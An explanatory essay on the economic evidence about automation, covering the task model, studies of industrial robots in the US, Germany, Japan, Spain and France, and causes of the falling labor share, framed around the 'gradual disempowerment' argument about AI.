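# Automation, Task Displacement and the Falling Labor Share: The Economic Evidence

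## The task model of automation and the argument about bargaining power

Automation is the use of machines for work that people used to do. Economists measure its effects on employment, wages and the labor share, which is the fraction of an economy's income paid to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, land, software and companies. These measures can move in different directions. If an economy's income grows by half while its labor share falls from 70 to 60 percent, workers as a group earn more but receive a smaller share of the total.

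The fear that machines will leave people without work is old. John Maynard Keynes predicted "technological unemployment" nearly a century ago, and the economist Wassily Leontief later doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, recalled both predictions and noted that neither had come true. Artificial intelligence has revived the fear and added a concern about political power. Workers can bargain because others need their work, so if a technology does the work instead, they could lose influence as well as pay. Economic disempowerment means that people lose their influence over the economy and the state because nobody needs their work any longer.

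### The disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could lead people to lose control of their societies without a sudden event, such as an attack by someone misusing the technology or an AI system seizing control. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns such events. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep the population educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than deliberate steering, and that its importance is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it.

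The part of the argument that economic evidence can address has three premises: automation lowers the demand for human work, this shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, and people who aren't needed as workers lose political influence.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines left people with plenty to do, because each machine took over something narrow, such as weaving or arithmetic. A calculator adds up the figures, but someone still has to know which figures to add. AI could do both, which would leave displaced workers with no neighboring task to move into. Competition would then push firms to replace people, because a company that insists on human staff and oversight loses business to one that does not. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, with few equivalents for software. Some of the damage could come early, since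 young people and firms have less reason to invest in a skill they expect a machine to acquire.

The premise about income starts from the fact that most people have money to spend because they work. Kulveit and colleagues put the US labor share at around 60 percent and call it stable for over a century, though it has fallen in recent decades. If AI did most of the work, the money that now pays wages would go to whoever owns the AI.

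People could lose economic influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people keep or even increase their wealth, through shares, government transfers or a universal basic income, while their role in the economy shrinks. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and the share of spending that ordinary people control falls from 60 to 12 percent. Their purchasing power doubles, but their influence over what the economy produces falls by four-fifths. Standard statistics on growth and living standards would show only the gains. In the harsher version, "absolute disempowerment", people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

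Kulveit and colleagues distrust redistribution, the obvious remedy, because of the third premise. A government that taxes AI companies and sends everyone a check no longer depends on its citizens' earnings, but they depend on its payments. The citizens' economic problem becomes a political one, and how serious it is depends on whether governments look after people because they need them.

### States that live on oil

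Nobody can test that directly, since no country has yet run without its people's work. The nearest comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource, usually oil, and tax their citizens only slightly. A ruler with oil money can ask little of the population and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Drago bases his argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on this comparison. He argues that states living on revenue from AI companies, as rentier states live on oil, would stop investing in schools and workers. He would conclude that the curse had arrived if corporate taxes' share of government revenue rose until budgets looked like those of oil states. In 2022, that share was 11.5 percent in the average OECD country and 6.5 percent in the United States.

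A large body of research on oil and politics supports part of this argument. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the studies published since 2001 and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil has a nontrivial negative effect on democracy. Among countries that began under authoritarian rule, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy between 1960 and 2008. Skeptics reply that the causation may run the other way, because troubled regimes might pump more oil. Ross answers that bad government scares drillers away, since rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometer as poorer countries do. That would make a resource curse harder to detect in the data.

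Yet the strongest evidence is about the survival of dictatorships. The disempowerment argument that Kulveit and colleagues make, at least as it applies to rich countries, is about democracies that decay, and studies of oil's effect on democracies disagree. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a smaller group finds that it helps wealthy democracies with strong institutions and harms weak ones.

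The comparison also conflates two outcomes, living standards and political power. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the tokens AI companies use to meter their services, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where oil has left most citizens in abject poverty. This is wrong about Oman. Drago himself quotes figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, another autocracy. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who see threats to their own survival buy off the population, while others have no need to. Omanis became healthier without gaining the power to remove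 their ruler, which is close to what relative disempowerment would look like. Eibl and Hertog's explanation also gives some support to another worry of Kulveit and colleagues, that AI surveillance and automated security forces would make unrest less threatening to rulers.

Norway is the standard counterexample, a country that relies heavily on oil and gas yet is rich, equal and thoroughly democratic. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, attribute this largely to timing. When production began in 1973, the country already had a long democratic tradition, a competent civil service and a strong labor movement, which left many groups able to block any attempt by a few to grab the money. Most voters also had reason to prefer public services to tax cuts, since tax cuts favor the rich. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising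 Inequality?*, written before the September 2025 election, still describes the country as an exception to the resource curse.

It is debatable how much one exception proves. When Drago's essay grew into a series, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause. One reply quoted the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that dependence on one export shapes a state unless serious state building came first. On that reading, Norway fits the theory, and the democracies now adopting AI are more like Norway than Congo.

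But Norway's oil never replaced its workers. Mehlum and colleagues show that the fraction of adults in the labor force rose during the oil era, from about 65 percent in 1970 to 80 percent in 2006, as public child care and schooling brought women into paid work. Norwegians kept their jobs, their unions and their ability to strike while the oil money came in. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive when its government has a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers, but it doesn't show whether a democracy can survive when most people have no work to withhold. That situation would arise only if the first two premises came true.

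### How the task model works

Economists examine those two premises mainly with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, developed from earlier work. In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks, which are pieces of work that either people or machines can do. A warehouse clerk unloads boxes, checks labels, updates records and settles disputes with drivers, and a machine may take over one of these tasks and leave the rest to the clerk.

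A firm gives a task to a machine when two conditions hold: the technology exists, and it is cheaper. In *Robots and Jobs* the second condition has a simple formula. Let W be the wage and R the rental price of a robot, and let γ_L and γ_M be the amounts of the task that a worker and a robot get through in the same time. The proportional saving from using the robot is

π = 1 − (R/γ_M) / (W/γ_L).

If a worker does a unit of the task for $30 and a robot does it for $21, the robot saves 30 percent, so π is 0.3. If π is negative, the robot costs more than the worker and firms don't use it. An engineer's demonstration that a machine can do a task is therefore weak evidence that firms will use it.

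In this model, automation expands the set of tasks that machines can do. A better tool, such as a sharper saw, makes a carpenter more productive at the same tasks, whereas a cutting robot takes over the cutting. The immediate result of automation is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Automation cuts costs, which lowers prices and raises output, so firms need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. The workers who gain may be in different industries or towns from those who lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the losses from industrial robots outweighed the gains in the United States between 1990 and 2007.

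The size of the productivity effect depends on π, but displacement happens in full as soon as π is above zero. At least while plenty of other tasks remain, a machine that is barely cheaper than a worker therefore harms workers more than a much cheaper one, because it takes over the whole task but barely lowers costs. This is called "so-so automation". Self-checkout tills are a common example, since the store employs fewer cashiers and customers do the scanning, but groceries cost much the same.

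In the model, demand for labor also rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. This is the reinstatement effect. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the three effects to show that automation always lowers the labor share of value added but can raise or lower total labor demand, whereas new tasks always raise both.

### A worked example

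The simplest version of the model needs one equation. Assume that all tasks are equally important and that firms spend the same fraction of their costs on each, whatever it costs. If machines do a share β of the tasks, then the owners of machines receive a share β of the income and workers receive the rest. The labor share is 1−β, and the average wage is

wage = (1−β) × output per worker.

If β rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the labor share falls from 70 to 60 percent. Output per worker must then grow by at least 16.7 percent to keep wages from falling (0.70/0.60 ≈ 1.167).

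Cost savings alone would produce enough growth to keep wages level only if the machines were about 79 percent cheaper than the workers they replace. If they are 30 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 3 percent, because the newly automated tasks were a tenth of all costs, and output per worker grows by roughly the same amount. The new wage is then 1.03 × 0.60/0.70 of the old one, a fall of about 12 percent. An exact calculation, which lets firms use more of whatever has become cheaper, gives growth of 3.6 percent and a wage loss of 11 percent.

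If enough new tasks appear to bring the labor share back up to 65 percent, the growth needed to break even drops to 7.7 percent (0.70/0.65 = 1.077). With the same 3 percent growth as before, wages fall by only about 4 percent. To keep wages level, the machines would have to be about 52 percent cheaper than the workers they replace, instead of 79 percent.

These results depend on several assumptions, the most important of which concerns the supply of capital. The example lets output grow only through cost savings, as if the number of machines in the economy barely changed. But automation makes machines more profitable, so investors may build more of them. If they supply as many as firms want at an unchanged rental price, the same automation raises wages by about 6 percent, because each worker has about 65 percent more capital and output per worker grows by 24 percent. The labor share still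 falls to 60 percent. Whether wages fall by 12 percent or rise by 6 percent therefore depends on how much investment follows, and how fast. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) generalizes this point with a theorem in which the wage-maximizing labor share depends only on capital per worker.

The assumption that spending on each task is fixed also affects the result. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, like framing and roofing a house, then automated tasks take up a smaller part of the budget as they get cheaper, and more of the money goes to the tasks people still do. The labor share then falls by less than the share of tasks that machines have taken. The example also assumes that all workers are identical, so it can't show a cashier losing while an engineer gains. It further assumes that everyone has a job at the market wage. In *Robots and Jobs*, people can respond to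 lower pay by working less, so automation can reduce employment as well as wages.

The simple model also leaves out bargaining. Firms compete, and workers earn exactly what their work adds to output. There are no unions, no employers strong enough to hold pay down and no markups of price over cost. The model can therefore be used to work out when the first two premises of the disempowerment argument hold, but it does not include political influence.

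### Whether new kinds of work appear

Much depends on reinstatement, and there is good evidence that it happens. In *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) compared successive editions, from 1940 to 2018, of the index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify workers. Each edition adds new titles, such as conference planner and wind turbine technician. They estimate that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. They could not count these workers directly because the census groups people by broad occupation, not individual title, but even a much lower figure would rule out the idea that the economy has a fixed stock of tasks for machines to take over.

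Less encouragingly, the same study found that new work has shifted away from middle-paid jobs. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factories and offices. Since 1980, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser degree, in low-paid services. Autor and his co-authors also used patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from those that make its output more valuable. The automating inventions reduced demand for labor more after 1980 than before, but the benefit from the other inventions did not rise to match.

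Acemoglu and Restrepo reach a similar view from industry data for 1947 to 2017. They attribute the weaker growth in labor demand after 1987 to slower productivity growth and to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, which the slower reinstatement of labor through new tasks no longer offset.

This history does not settle how AI will affect work, because every new occupation since 1940 arose when people could do many things that machines could not. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on new tasks as fast as they appear, which would end reinstatement. The timing of the effect on wages would be hard to read because, in the wage equation, the same fall in the labor share takes more growth to offset as the share shrinks. To keep wages level, output per worker has to rise 16.7 percent when the labor share falls from 70 to 60 percent, but it has to double when the share falls from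 20 to 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path of this kind, in which wages rise through the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines have taken the last tasks. Years of rising pay would therefore not be evidence against a later collapse.

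## What studies of industrial robots found

Industrial robots offer the best-studied test of whether automation lowers demand for human work. An industrial robot runs without an operator, and its owner can reprogram it for different jobs, such as welding, painting or packing. Single-purpose machines such as looms and elevators don't count. The International Federation of Robotics surveys robot suppliers every year, so economists can follow the same kind of machine across industries and countries from 1993 on. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers, and western Europe added 1.6.

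### Comparing American commuting zones

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of US counties within which most residents both live and work. They had no count of robots for each zone, so they predicted the increase from the local industries. For each of 19 industries, they took the growth in robots per thousand workers and subtracted the growth that the industry's own expansion would explain. A zone's exposure is the average of these figures, weighted by local employment:

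exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × its adjusted growth in robots per thousand workers).

Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A town where carmakers employ a quarter of the workforce has an exposure of 5, and a town without a car plant has an exposure of zero.

American robot purchases are a poor measure of technological progress because firms also buy robots for other reasons. If a union pushed up wages at Detroit's car plants, the plants might buy robots and cut jobs, and anyone simply comparing robot purchases with employment would attribute all the job losses to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A wage dispute in Michigan has little influence on a Swedish factory,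 so adoption common to both places is more likely to be driven by the technology itself. They also used each zone's industry mix from 1970, before robots spread. The method fails if some other shock, such as new import competition, hit the same industries in all these countries.

The study covered employment and wages from 1990 to 2007, stopping before the Great Recession. One more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's private employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones. Around a third of the lost jobs were in factories, and most of the others were in businesses that depend on local spending, such as shops, builders and personal services. About three-quarters of the additional people without work had left the labor force, and no education group gained. Income from sources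 other than wages did not change measurably in the exposed zones, probably because the robots' owners often lived elsewhere.

Towns full of car and metal plants might have been declining even without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by looking at 1970 to 1990, and found that the zones later most exposed to robots had not been on a different path from other zones. Their main estimate for employment in that period is almost exactly zero. Giving small zones the same weight as large ones produces a less reassuring estimate, a decline of 0.22 points, though its margin of error includes zero.

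Chinese imports also destroyed factory jobs in these years, so they could explain some of the losses attributed to robots. But within manufacturing, the industries that adopted robots fastest tended to have less growth in Chinese imports. When Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for these imports and for the decline of routine jobs, the estimated effect of robots hardly changed. Imports had a larger overall effect, reducing the employment ratio by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times as much as robots did.

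They also tested whether other kinds of investment produced the same result and found that they did not. Zones whose industries invested more in computers, or in capital generally, had if anything better employment and wages. This fits the task model's distinction between automation and better tools.

The car industry's share of local jobs explains two-thirds of the variation in exposure to robots between zones, so anything else that happened to car towns could still distort the result, as Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge. When they estimated the effects separately, robots in other industries affected employment about as much as robots in car plants, but with a wider margin of error.

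### From local losses to a national figure

A comparison between places shows only how places more exposed to robots did relative to the rest, so it misses any effect that all places share. If robots make cars cheaper, families in Florida have more money for other things, and some jobs appear there. If employment falls by 1 percent in Detroit and rises by half a percent in Florida, the comparison shows a gap of 1.5 percentage points. That gap is larger than Detroit's loss and doesn't show whether the country as a whole gained or lost jobs.

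Adding up the local estimates would imply that robots eliminated about 756,000 jobs in the United States between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead estimated the national effect with a model in which zones trade with one another and share the income from capital. They assumed that robots cut the cost of a task by 30 percent and that one robot does the work of three people, and they set the responses of workers and robot suppliers to match the local estimates. In this model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That amounts to 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or about 400,000 in total. These are the paper's best-known numbers, but they depend on the model as well as the data, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about them than about the local effects.

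In the 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo instead gave a range for the national effect of one more robot per thousand workers, a fall of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent in wages. They got the high figures by attributing the whole local decline to robots. For the low figures, they counted only the decline in the industries that use robots most and assumed that something else caused the rest.

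The estimates also depend on the years studied. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the local employment effect shrank to 0.25 points while the wage effect grew to 1.1 percent. They suggest that some jobs came back as pay fell.

### Germany, Japan and the cross-country evidence

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth and lowered prices. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. Most industries use hardly any robots, however, and Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, showed that the results come from comparing those industries with the heavy users and break down among the heavy users alone. Industries such as carmaking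 and education differ in so many ways that robots may not explain the differences in their outcomes.

Germany is a better comparison because it has far more robots than the United States and researchers there repeated the American method. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 local labor markets from 1994 to 2014, using social security records that follow individual workers. They found no effect on total employment. Each robot was associated with the loss of 1.7 factory jobs and a gain of about 2 jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in firms that sell services to other businesses.

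Neither the loss nor the gain is clearly different from zero once Dauth and colleagues allow for the shocks shared by regions with similar industries. Because of these shared shocks, the regions aren't independent pieces of evidence. The estimate for total employment is still precise enough to make a loss of six jobs per robot, as in the American zones, very unlikely.

The individual records also show that German factory workers who already had jobs became more likely to stay with their employer, often moving into better-paid work in the same plant. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started out in services instead. More of them also went to university, so they may not have been worse off in the long run. Average earnings hardly changed, but earnings fell substantially for workers who had to leave their plants. Factory job losses were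 concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which suggests that institutions influence how robots affect workers.

In Japan, by contrast, *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) found that cheaper robots raised employment. It used records from 1978 to 2017 that give robot prices by use, such as welding or assembly. The price of welding robots fell sharply and that of assembly robots fell less, so some industries got larger price cuts than others. A 1 percent fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by 1.54 percent and employment by 0.44 percent. The industries' output also grew, which suggests that firms cut their costs, sold more and hired people to produce the extra output.

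Adachi and colleagues then compared local areas, as the American study had. One more robot per thousand workers raised local employment by 1.9 percent, compared with a fall of 1.7 percent in the United States. Hourly wages rose by 4 percent, while average hours fell by 2 percent.

The contrast with the American results is smaller than it seems. Population in the Japanese areas grew almost as fast as employment, so the employment-to-population ratio, the main measure in the American research, did not change detectably. If many of the newcomers left jobs elsewhere in Japan, the local employment gain also overstates the national one.

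The Japanese study may also measure something different. In the task model, a cheaper robot for a task machines already do lowers costs without displacing anyone, so it should raise the demand for labor. Falling robot prices capture both this kind of progress and the spread of robots to new tasks, whereas the model behind the American estimates covers only new tasks. Adachi and colleagues could not separate the two. They add that long-term contracts and company-level unions may have made Japanese workers more willing to accept robots.

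### Why firms with robots add jobs

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the American results most directly, because firms that buy robots usually grow. In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that were already doing better were more likely to adopt robots, so a raw comparison would overstate the gains from adoption. The working paper version adjusted for this by giving more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters. Within four years, adoption raised output by 20 to 25 percent and employment by about 10 percent, while labor's share of costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Firms without robots lost a substantial number of jobs.

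A firm that adopts robots can add workers even as employment in its industry falls. For example, two firms might each employ 100 people and make 100 chairs a day. One buys robots and now needs only 0.8 workers per chair. It cuts its price and sells 140 chairs, so it employs 112 people. Its rival's sales drop to 75 chairs, and it keeps 75 people. Together the firms now make 215 chairs instead of 200, but employ 187 people instead of 200. A researcher who compared the two firms would see employment rise by 12 percent at the adopter and fall by 25 percent at its rival, and might wrongly conclude that robots raised employment in the industry.

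In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo identified 598 French manufacturers, out of about 55,000, that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Employment at these firms grew by around 11 percent relative to other firms, and their labor share fell. But their competitors cut jobs, and those losses outweighed the adopters' gains. A 20-percentage-point increase in an industry's robot adoption, weighted by firm size, was associated with a fall of about 3 percent in its employment.

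Even this doesn't settle the national effect, because cheaper chairs leave customers with money to spend in other industries. A firm-level study leaves out rival firms, an industry study leaves out other industries, and a local study leaves out the rest of the country. Timing is also a problem, and better data on firms won't entirely remove it. A company with a full order book has reason to buy robots and hire people in the same year, so the robots appear to have caused hiring that was due to the orders.

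### Automation and American wage inequality

Robots are only one form of automation, and a small one in the years these studies cover. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how all automation affected relative pay. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth, and estimated the fraction of each group's tasks that machines had taken over. The estimate is high for groups whose members did routine work in industries where the labor share fell sharply, typically high school graduates on assembly lines. It is close to zero for people with postgraduate degrees.

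The groups that lost the most tasks also had the weakest wage growth between 1980 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the change in pay differences between groups to this task displacement. The figure excludes inequality among people of the same age, education and background, which also grew. In their model, the weak productivity growth of the same period results from so-so automation.

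The main objection is that Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation from the fall in an industry's labor share, which can have other causes. If a few firms gain the power to charge higher prices, the labor share falls without any new machines. To address this, they control for market power, imports and the decline of unions, and repeat the analysis using only the part of the fall associated with robots, specialized machinery and software. The relationship holds in both tests. Automation is therefore likely a major cause, but the exact percentage depends on how well these measures separate it from everything else that hurt routine workers in the same industries.

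### Where the designs agree and where they clash

The evidence is most consistent on which workers lose. Routine factory workers lose out in the United States, the low-skilled do a smaller share of the work across the 17 countries, and German factories have fewer openings for young people. Japan is the exception, as workers with and without degrees gained there. There is also broad agreement across study designs that robots raise output and shift income away from labor where firms install them. In addition to the Spanish and French results, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in an American industry's labor share between 1992 and 2007, even as its value added grew.

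The studies disagree about total employment and average wages. A meta-analysis by Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic, first circulated in 2024, combined 644 estimates of the employment effect from 33 studies. It found that journals and authors favor negative results, especially on wages, and that the average effect is close to zero after correcting for this bias. An average near zero is compatible with losses in the United States and gains in Japan, so it does not prove that robots harm nobody.

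In Germany, new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs, whereas in American commuting zones local services shrank along with the factories. The task model allows for either outcome, depending on the size of the productivity effect. The German study suggests that the results differed partly because robots there did not cause mass layoffs, so local shops kept their customers.

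## Why labor's share of income has fallen

Robots lower the labor share where firms install them, but they are only a small part of all automation. The second premise of the disempowerment argument is that automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital across the whole economy, so the evidence for it has to come from national accounts. These show a clear fall in the labor share, but economists disagree about how large the fall is and even more about what caused it.

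### What the figures measure

The official US labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The peak was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, as the journalist Matt Phillips showed in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The Bureau's index for the series, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), fell a further 0.7 percent in the third quarter. The Bureau put the fall over the whole year at 1.6 percent, or a little under one percentage point.

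News reports in December 2026 gave a lower number. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. That figure divides only employees' pay and benefits by all domestic income. The official series leaves out farms, government and owner-occupied housing, so it covers about 76 percent of GDP, and it adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

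*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) sets out the accounts for 2019, which show how much the definition of the labor share matters. GDP was $21.5 trillion, and employees received $11.4 trillion, or 53 percent. Another $1.6 trillion went to the self-employed, whose income is partly pay for work and partly a return on what they own, and $1.5 trillion went to taxes on production, net of subsidies. Excluding those two items from the total raises the labor share to 62 percent. Also subtracting the $3.5 trillion of depreciation (the wear and obsolescence of buildings, machines and software) raises it to 76 percent. Comparing figures that use different definitions can therefore show a large rise or fall that never happened.

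Self-employment income is the hardest to classify. A driver who owns a car earns money for both driving and supplying the car, but the tax office sees only the total. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that labor's share of self-employment income is the same as its share in the rest of the economy. He calculated six measures of the US labor share from 1929 to 2022, and the table gives the change in each one's trend, in percentage points.

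| Measure | 1929–2022 | 1946–2022 | Per decade, 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, self-employed with the same labor share | −3.0 | −6.5 | −1.8 |
| Whole economy, self-employed with the same hourly wage | −13.0 | −9.3 | −2.3 |
| Without housing | −4.4 | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| Without government | −2.7 | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| With an estimated return on government property | −5.6 | −5.1 | −2.3 |
| Corporations only | −8.2 | −7.2 | −3.3 |

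All six measures of labor's share fall, and they match most closely in recent decades. Pooling them, Karabarbounis estimates that the share has fallen by 5.4 percentage points since 1929 and 6.9 points since 1946.

Some economists think much of the decline in labor's share comes from accounting. Software and computers lose value faster than buildings, so as firms buy more of them, depreciation takes up more of gross income and the labor share falls, even if workers and owners split the rest as before. Counting research as an investment also lowers the measured share. Suppose a company's output is worth 100 and it pays 65 in wages, some of them to researchers. If statisticians count the research as an investment worth 8, output becomes 108, wages stay at 65, and the labor share drops from 65 to about 60 percent. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that the treatment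 of intellectual property accounts for the entire US decline since the late 1940s. Karabarbounis defends the official treatment on the grounds that research brings its owners future income, like any other investment. On that view, the fall is real, but part of it reflects the growing importance of ideas and software that companies own.

The labor share has also fallen in most other countries. In 27 countries that produce about half of the world's output, the median decline between 1980 and 2019 was 6.7 points. Among the 16 largest economies, it rose only in Brazil, Britain and Russia. The start date matters here too. In a broader sample of 57 countries from 1995 to 2019, the median decline was 2.5 points, and the labor share rose in at least a quarter of them. Karabarbounis argues that countries as different as India and the United States are unlikely to have had the same trend for unrelated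 reasons, so he looks for common causes.

### Cheaper machines

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued that firms have replaced workers with computers and other investment goods because these goods have become much cheaper relative to consumer goods. They attributed about half of the global fall in labor's share to this.

It is not obvious that cheaper machines should lower the labor share. Firms buy more of them but pay less for each, so total spending on machines can go either way. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. Karabarbounis derives the labor share of a firm that maximizes profit:

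labor share = (1/μθ) × [1 − α^σ × (A/μR)^(σ−1)].

R is the cost of using capital, A is capital's productivity, and α is capital's weight in production. The markup μ is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit, and θ is the ratio of the revenue an extra worker brings in to the wage. When μ and θ both equal 1, the second term in the brackets is capital's share of income.

Suppose that capital's share is 35 percent and the rental price of capital, R, falls by a quarter, so that 1/R rises by a third. Capital's share is then multiplied by (4/3)^(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If σ is 1.25, about what Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated, this factor is 1.07 and the labor share falls from 65 to 62.4 percent. If σ is 1, the labor share doesn't change, and if σ is 0.7, it rises to 67.9 percent. Cheaper capital can therefore explain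 the decline only if σ is above 1.

Robert Chirinko's 2008 review found that most estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, were below 1. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, put σ at 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates 0.92 for the United States between 1954 and 2019 and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries, mostly between 1995 and 2021.

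Karabarbounis, who is defending his own result, replies that many low estimates rely on wage data and omit other factors that move with wages. He also argues that σ can be higher for an economy than for any firm in it. For example, one firm might use only workers and another only machines. Neither can substitute one for the other, but if machines improve, customers move to the second firm, and the economy as a whole replaces labor with capital. This argument is a good reason to distrust estimates from single factories. It applies less to Oberfield and Raval's estimate, which includes shifts of production between factories and between manufacturing industries and is still well below 1, although it covers only American manufacturing.

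In Karabarbounis's formula, a machine that takes over a new task raises α, which lowers the labor share whatever the value of σ. A low σ is therefore evidence against cheap capital as the cause of the decline, but not against displacement.

### Superstar firms and markups

The labor share can also fall without any change in how firms produce, when superstar firms gain market share. These firms are highly productive and pay out a small part of their value added to workers. Suppose an industry has two firms with labor shares of 70 and 40 percent. If each produces half of the value added, the industry's labor share is 55 percent. If the second firm grows until it produces 70 percent of the value added, the industry's labor share drops to 49 percent (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40), though neither firm's own share has changed.

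David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found this pattern in US census data from 1982 to 2012 (*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, 2020). Most of the decline came from the growth of firms with low labor shares, and it was larger in industries where sales became more concentrated. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent (2021) confirmed part of this for manufacturing. Between 1967 and 2012, the sector's labor share fell from 62 to 41 percent, while that of the typical factory rose by about 3 points. But they found that a factory's labor share fell as the factory grew and usually recovered within five to eight years, so real superstars are less permanent than the second firm in the example.

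Industry data cannot distinguish the superstar-firm explanation from automation. In the United States, the labor share fell in 16 of 20 industries between 1987 and 2021, and Karabarbounis finds that these declines within industries account for roughly the whole national fall. That rules out a simple shift of the economy from, say, construction to real estate. But an industry's labor share falls both when a firm automates and when a superstar firm takes customers from a rival in the same industry.

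Superstar firms may have grown because they are more productive or because they face less competition. Less competition should raise markups. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) estimated that American firms' prices rose from about 20 percent to about 60 percent above the cost of an extra unit in roughly forty years. Karabarbounis agrees that markups have increased but considers this estimate implausibly large. By his formula, with σ at 1 and nothing else changing, a rise in the markup μ from 1.2 to 1.6 would cut the labor share by a quarter, for example from 64 to 48 percent. None of his six measures of the labor share has fallen that far, even since 1946.

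Another test is to trace where the income that workers lost went. If cheaper capital or automation were the only cause, that income should reappear as payments for capital. If markups were the cause, payments for capital should shrink too, and both losses should appear as profit beyond what investors need to earn. On this basis, Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed the other half of the global decline to markups, which they estimated had risen by 6 percentage points in four decades. Simcha Barkai (2020) found a rise of 17 points in the United States. Both results depend on measuring the cost of capital well, because unmeasured investment or risk could make ordinary returns look like excess profit.

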